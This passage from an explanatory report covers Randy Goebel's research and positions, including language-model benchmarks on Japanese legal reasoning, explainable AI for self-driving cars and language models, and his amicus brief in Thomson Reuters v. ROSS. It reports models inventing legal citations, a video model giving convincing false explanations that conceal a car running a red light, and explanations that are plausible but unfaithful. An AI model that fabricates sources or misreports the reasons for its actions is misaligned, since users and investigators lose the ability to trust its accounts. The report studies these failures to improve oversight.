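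*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2026) tested case-based reasoning more directly. Suppose a company won a trade secrets case partly because its former employee had signed a confidentiality agreement, but the employee in a new case signed nothing. The employee's lawyer will stress that difference. The company's lawyer can play it down if other facts show that the employee knew the information was secret. The researchers call a difference significant if one side can stress it and the other cannot play it down.

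Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received artificial pairs of cases and a chart of how facts support legal arguments. They were good at listing the differences between cases, but found the full set of significant ones only 11% to 34% of the time. Under the strict marking, one missing or extra item made the whole answer wrong. Even so, the results cast doubt on Red Sky Alliance's remark that language models are relatively good at case-based reasoning.

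### Do machines fail at the yes/no decision?

In 2026, the best programs made the correct yes/no decision on about 95% of the bar exam statements, whether or not they had to find the articles themselves. They did much worse at finding the precedents that a judge had cited. These results don't support Red Sky Alliance's claim that AI "stumbles hardest" on the yes/no decision, or Winsome Marketing's that it "collapses" there.

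COLIEE's statements cover only the Civil Code, however. *JBE-QA* (Cao, Nishino and colleagues, including Satoh, 2025) assembles 3,464 true-or-false statements from the 2015–2024 bar exams that also cover the Penal Code and the Constitution. The models had to answer without seeing the relevant articles. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning switched on and four solved examples, did best of the 26 models and settings, with an F1 of 0.861. Random guessing would give 0.488. GPT-5 scored 0.794 without examples.

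The lowest scores in that test are a poor measure of legal knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 of 0.055 because it kept adding explanations when told to reply only with 1 or 0, and the researchers counted those replies as "false". After seeing four examples of the right format, it scored 0.751.

Every model failed on one question about arson. A man who lives alone burns down his own insured house to collect the insurance. The statement to be judged was that he is guilty of burning an uninhabited building belonging to another person. The statement is true, even though it sounds false in everyday language, because in Japanese law "uninhabited" here means that nobody except the offender lives there, and the law treats an insured building as someone else's.

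Models have done far worse on the bar exam's essays, which require them to spot the legal issues in a long story, choose the relevant law and argue for a conclusion. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), seven legal experts marked 189 answers by GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus. The average mark was 25.6 out of 100, and in the real exam anything below 25 is an automatic fail. The experts rated 86% of the answers poor and none excellent. Even when given sample answers and the relevant laws, the best performer, Claude 3 Opus, averaged only 37.1.

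The models also cited law that was wrong or did not exist. A law graduate checked every reference and found that 15% of references to laws and 67% of references to precedents were false. Supplying the relevant laws reduced the errors. Each expert marked a different subject, so the study cannot show whether a second marker would have agreed.

These results show that by 2025 AI could answer most yes/no questions about Japanese law, while the models tested on essays could not write a good legal argument. The essays came from models released between March 2024 and April 2025, and the newest model in *JBE-QA* dates from September 2025, so the results don't show how well the models of late 2026 would do.

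### Goebel on AI in the courts

Goebel wants AI to help lawyers and judges rather than replace them. In 2022 he told Amii that AI could take over the most tedious parts of legal research and reduce delays that can last years. He also suggested that a website could answer simple legal questions for people who don't need to meet a lawyer, though it would not replace human expertise.

Canadian judges can throw out criminal cases that exceed the time limits set by the Supreme Court's *Jordan* decision. Red Sky Alliance reports that Goebel and his co-authors see a role here for a toolbox of specialised systems, each helping with one part of legal work, rather than a single "godlike" AI that does everything.

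The 2026 results partly support this preference. NOWJ's best model for finding precedents was a small one built around features of legal cases, which beat its larger general-purpose ranking models. For yes/no answers, a better general model helped more than a more elaborate system. When DU reran Task 3 after the contest with a newer Qwen model and a new prompt, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 91.5%. Its most elaborate official system, which added several search methods and repeated voting to the older model, scored only 75.6%.

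## Explainable AI and positions taken in public

Goebel's xAI Lab works on AI systems that produce correct outputs and give reasons for them. Unlike Theorist, a neural network does not list the assumptions behind its answer. Goebel has published on this problem since at least 2018, when he was first author of the conference paper *Explainable AI: the new 42?* He has also supported ROSS Intelligence, a company he had advised, in a prominent copyright case about AI training data.

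### What the lab wants from an explanation

In its undated statement *Vision and goals of the Amii Explainable AI (xAI) Lab*, the Amii XAI Lab says accuracy is not enough when a prediction informs a medical or legal decision. The lab wants systems that make these predictions to produce "supporting explanations" too. A doctor could then question a diagnosis, a developer could find faults in the model and a trainee could learn from it.

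For this, a system needs an internal model of its subject. Expert systems, an earlier kind of AI program, had one made of rules that people had to supply, which took too much work for large subjects. The lab wants to use machine learning to build explainable models instead.

The lab compares a good explanation to the work of a good teacher, who finds out what a student already understands and starts from there. A surgeon and a patient may therefore need different explanations of the same scan. The lab also insists that explanations are "NEVER domain independent", so a system that explains diagnoses needs some medical knowledge. Two recent papers that Goebel co-wrote are less ambitious and mostly test how well existing AI models and tools can explain a decision.

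### Explanations in self-driving cars

Traditional self-driving software has separate modules for tasks such as perception, planning and control, so engineers can trace a mistake to one of them. In newer "end-to-end" designs, a single network turns sensor data directly into steering and braking, which can improve performance but makes mistakes harder to trace. Earlier researchers valued explanations mainly as a way to win public trust. In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel argue that explanations can also make the cars safer.

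In one of their examples, researchers at the security company McAfee put a small black sticker on a 35 mph speed limit sign. A Tesla Model S read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. A passenger might not have noticed the sticker or understood why the car sped up. If the dashboard had displayed "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating", the passenger could have recognised the mistake and pressed an emergency stop button. Engineers could also have found the error later in a log of the car's actions and explanations.

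The passenger would have needed enough time to react, though. The paper cites an experiment that gave people either four or seven seconds' notice before they had to take over a car. Those with less notice reacted faster but took over less well.

For their own experiment, the three researchers chose six driving clips, each 4 to 12 seconds long, and asked Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about videos, to explain what was happening. It answered correctly on three clips of real roads, where the questions were straightforward. It answered wrongly on three simulated clips:

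- There was no traffic light in one scene, but after a misleading question the model reported a red light.
- In another, the car turned right. Asked why it was turning left, the model replied that it was avoiding oncoming traffic.
- In the last, the car drove through a red light, and the model explained that the light had turned green.

The researchers consider the red-light case the most dangerous kind, because the car did something unsafe and the explanation hid it. They suggest training such models on misleading questions, and they would rather a model gave no explanation than a convincing false one.

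Six hand-picked clips can show that these failures happen but not how often. All the wrong answers came from simulated scenes, so the experiment also cannot separate the effect of the questions from that of the simulation. More fundamentally, Video-LLaVA watched the clips but did not drive the car, so even its correct answers described what a viewer could see, which may differ from what made the car act.

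The paper also discusses an experiment in which Cui and colleagues examined a driving system's own decisions. They applied SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to an output, to a program that had learned to follow another car. The program's five inputs were the distance between the cars and the speed of each car in two directions. Only the distance and the two forward speeds had much influence on whether the program slowed down, sped up or did neither. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel conclude that developers could simplify the system by removing the other two inputs.

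Explanations could also help after an accident. In the "Molly problem", which another group devised, an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road and nobody sees it. The three researchers propose that investigators use the car's log to find out whether it detected her and braked, whether it registered the collision and stopped, and whether it then called the emergency services. The log would be misleading if the reasons it recorded were not the ones that caused the car's actions.

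### Plausible and faithful explanations

The same problem affects language models, which can justify an answer persuasively with reasons that played no part in producing it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it seems to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its answer.

Goebel and ten co-authors accept this objection in *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025). They argue that faithful explanations can help people decide when to trust a language model, but unfaithful ones cannot. In their example, a model solves a word problem in which someone starts with 10 apples, eats 3 and collects 5, leaving 12. The written steps are correct, but they do not show whether the model did the arithmetic or recalled a similar problem from its training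 data.

Researchers can also study a network's internal workings directly, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. The paper reviews dozens of such studies but concludes that the approach is still hard to apply to the largest models. A single artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, and finding the parts responsible for one behaviour can take thousands of test runs. The paper's own examples therefore concern explanations of individual answers.

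In October 2024 the researchers gave ChatGPT a radiology report and asked whether the patient had Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disease. The report described two abnormal stretches of the small intestine, the longer one 18 to 20 cm. ChatGPT answered yes and cited the thickened wall, the loss of folds and the second abnormal area. These reasons are sensible, but they may not have led to the answer, because the model produced them by predicting likely words, as it does all its text.

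A tool called LIME takes a different approach and tests the model from outside. It removes words from the input at random, records how the model's output changes and fits a simpler model to the results. If f is the original model and g the simpler one, LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g) + λΩ(g)

L measures how much the two models' outputs differ on inputs similar to the original, Ω measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how much that complexity counts. The weights in g show which words mattered most. The researchers tried LIME on BERT, an older language model, which had classified a chest report as normal. The most influential word was "no", which appears in phrases such as "no pleural effusion". But g only approximates f, so its weights may not reflect how BERT actually classified the report.

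The researchers prefer rationale extraction, which trains two networks together. The first selects words from the report, and the second makes the diagnosis from those words alone. The researchers say this guarantees that the selected words are the reason for the decision. In another Crohn's disease case, the selected words supported a correct diagnosis.

That guarantee applies only to the second network, which cannot use words it never receives. The first network reads the whole report, so the omitted words can still affect which ones it selects. The method also does not show how the second network weighs the words. Developers cannot use it to explain an existing chatbot's answers, because they have to build the system this way from the start.

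The researchers propose stress tests for language models that explain themselves. They showed four driving scenes to Video-LLaMA2, another model that answers questions about videos, and followed its first answer with harder questions about why something happened, why it happened rather than something else, and what would have happened if the scene had been different. The model answered correctly on three scenes. On the remaining scene, its first explanation was wrong, and it could not justify that explanation when questioned further.

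They use this to derive four conditions for trusting an explanation. The model should answer questions about causes correctly, handle questions about alternatives, distinguish facts from beliefs, and indicate when it cannot answer instead of making up an answer.

These tests can expose bad explanations, but they do not resolve the objection about faithfulness, because a medical student who guesses a diagnosis and then works out the textbook reasons for it could pass all of them. Rationale extraction addresses the objection better because it limits what the system can use to make its decision.

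The paper also applies the lab's teacher analogy to different audiences. For example, a general user might need only a short reason for a pneumonia diagnosis. A doctor would also want the evidence, such as a 2 cm opacity in a particular part of the lung, and a developer might need to inspect the network.

### How ROSS used Westlaw

Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded ROSS Intelligence, which built a search engine for lawyers. Users typed a legal question in ordinary language and got back relevant passages from court opinions. Its main competitor was Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters. Anyone may copy American court opinions, but Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each opinion, and Thomson Reuters claims copyright in those.

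ROSS asked for a licence to use Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused. ROSS then bought about 25,000 training memos from LegalEase. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The writers based many questions on Westlaw headnotes. For instance, a headnote stating that an original work needs some minimal creativity might become the question of whether originality requires minimal creativity. ROSS's program learned from the memos which passages answered which questions, and it showed users the passages but never the headnotes.

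Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas left most of the dispute for a jury, but he later changed his mind. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Bibas (2025) likened a headnote's editor to a sculptor, who creates something by choosing what to cut away. He compared 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and the opinions, and ruled that ROSS had infringed 2,243 of them, provided their copyrights were still valid.

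ROSS argued that its copying was fair use, which American law permits without a licence. Bibas considered the four factors that the law lists:

| Factor | In favour of | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Thomson Reuters | ROSS used the headnotes commercially to build a competing research tool |
| Nature of the original | ROSS | The headnotes were not very creative |
| Amount used | ROSS | Users never saw the headnotes |
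| Effect on the market | Thomson Reuters | ROSS meant to replace Westlaw, and its copying could affect a potential market for training data |

He gave the last factor the most weight and ruled against ROSS. Under the first factor, he decided that the use was not "transformative", meaning that it did not have a further purpose or a different character from the original. He defined generative AI as AI that writes new content, called it undisputed that ROSS's AI was not generative, and noted that he was ruling only on non-generative AI.

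### Goebel's brief for ROSS

Goebel became an adviser to ROSS in 2017. Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Co. ROSS Appoints AI Guru Randy Goebel As Advisor* quotes him as saying recent progress had made it possible to tackle "previously impossible challenges in legal reasoning". Andrew Arruda, then ROSS's chief executive, said Goebel would work with its AI team. There is no public record of when the role ended.

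ROSS appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware. On 29 September 2025, Goebel and the technical writer Larry Ullman filed an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. Its statement of interest mentions Goebel's professorship, his work on COLIEE and his role in founding Amii, but not his advisory role at ROSS. The brief includes a certification that neither side's lawyers wrote it and that no outsider paid for it, but this does not cover past advisory work.

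Goebel and Ullman (2025), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Randy Goebel and Larry Ullman*, begin from the premise that Bibas's decision depended on ROSS's AI not being generative. They read him as believing that only generative AI could be transformative. This overstates what he wrote. When he compared ROSS with Westlaw, Bibas mentioned that the AI was not generative, but his main reason was that ROSS had used the headnotes commercially for a very similar purpose.

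Their next premise is that AI does not divide neatly into generative and non-generative systems. They say it can be classified by technology, capability, function or purpose, and that "generative" is only one purpose, alongside "predictive", "assistive" and "conversational". They compare Bibas's distinction to dividing the animal kingdom into "horse" and "not horse". That division would be a poor way to organise zoology, but it makes sense for a rule that applies only to horses. Likewise, a court does not need a complete classification of AI to ask whether a program writes new text.

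They then argue that products like ChatGPT have led people to misunderstand the word "generative". In their view, a system is generative if it turns large amounts of data into a "brain" of expertise, even if users never see that happen, so they count Siri setting a timer as generative AI. This definition would cover almost any system that learns from data, which leaves the word with little use.

Finally, Goebel and Ullman apply this definition to ROSS. Its system built a "brain" that stored cases by meaning, worked out what a user was asking and found cases that expressed the same idea in different words, which a traditional search for exact terms could miss. They conclude that ROSS created something new and did not just "spit back" existing opinions, as Bibas had put it.

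This is their strongest technical point, because training did produce something that neither the headnotes nor the opinions contained. Bibas had accepted that ROSS turned the headnotes into numerical data about relationships among legal words, and said that this made the first factor "much trickier". ROSS had cited earlier cases that allowed companies to copy software as an intermediate step towards a new product. Bibas replied that those cases concerned computer code, and that the copying in them had been necessary. Goebel and Ullman do not address that distinction or his finding about the market, so showing that ROSS had built something new was not enough to show that its copying was fair.

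### The appeal ruling

The Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September 2026, exactly a year after Goebel and Ullman filed their brief. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She described ROSS's AI as not generative because it returned existing passages and created no new expression, which is the definition Goebel and Ullman had asked the court to reject.

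The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair. ROSS had advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), Montgomery-Reeves acknowledged that AI training was a slightly different use of the headnotes but called it "minimally transformative at best". The decisive fact was that the training served a competing research service.

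Dave Hansen of Authors Alliance, a group that promotes wide access to authors' work, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got "merger" wrong and did a disservice to fair use. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect a statement if there are only a few ways to express the fact or idea behind it. The group's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025) had already made this argument against Bibas's decision, finding little creativity in the individual headnotes. Bibas had answered that there are many ways to state a point of law. The merger objection is more direct than Goebel and Ullman's, because if copyright does not protect the headnotes, it does not matter whether ROSS's AI was generative.

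The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, took the other side. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sees the decision as a warning to companies that make generative AI. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in pending AI lawsuits. If courts extend that reasoning to generative AI, ROSS's defence might have failed even if the company had persuaded the judges that its system was generative.

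### Risk, regulation and trust

Outside the courts, most of what Goebel has said about regulation and trust appears in co-authored papers. He has put his name to the positions in them, but he might not express them the same way himself.

In the 2024 driving paper, he and his co-authors say that explanations could help authorities check whether self-driving cars follow the rules, and so approve at least semi-autonomous vehicles for wide use. The 2025 paper on language models supports legal requirements for high-risk AI systems to be able to explain their outputs. It also supports safeguards on what models produce, such as refusing dangerous requests and referring people who ask about medicines to a reliable source, and cites the EU's AI Act and the *International AI Safety Report*, among others, in favour of them.

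Atakishiyev and colleagues define trust as a user's willingness to adopt an AI system and believe its conclusions. They say that explanations "might foster trust" if people use them appropriately, and they advise users to check whether an explanation supports the answer. They also raise, but do not settle, the question of whether the organisation behind a model or the person who relied on it is responsible when the model makes a serious mistake. They mention an airline whose chatbot gave a customer wrong information.

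In the ROSS brief, Goebel warned that a legal rule based on a misunderstanding of AI could hold back useful technology. A person can oppose a particular copyright ruling and still want AI systems to be explainable. Goebel has no known public position on catastrophic risk from AI or on a pause in its development.
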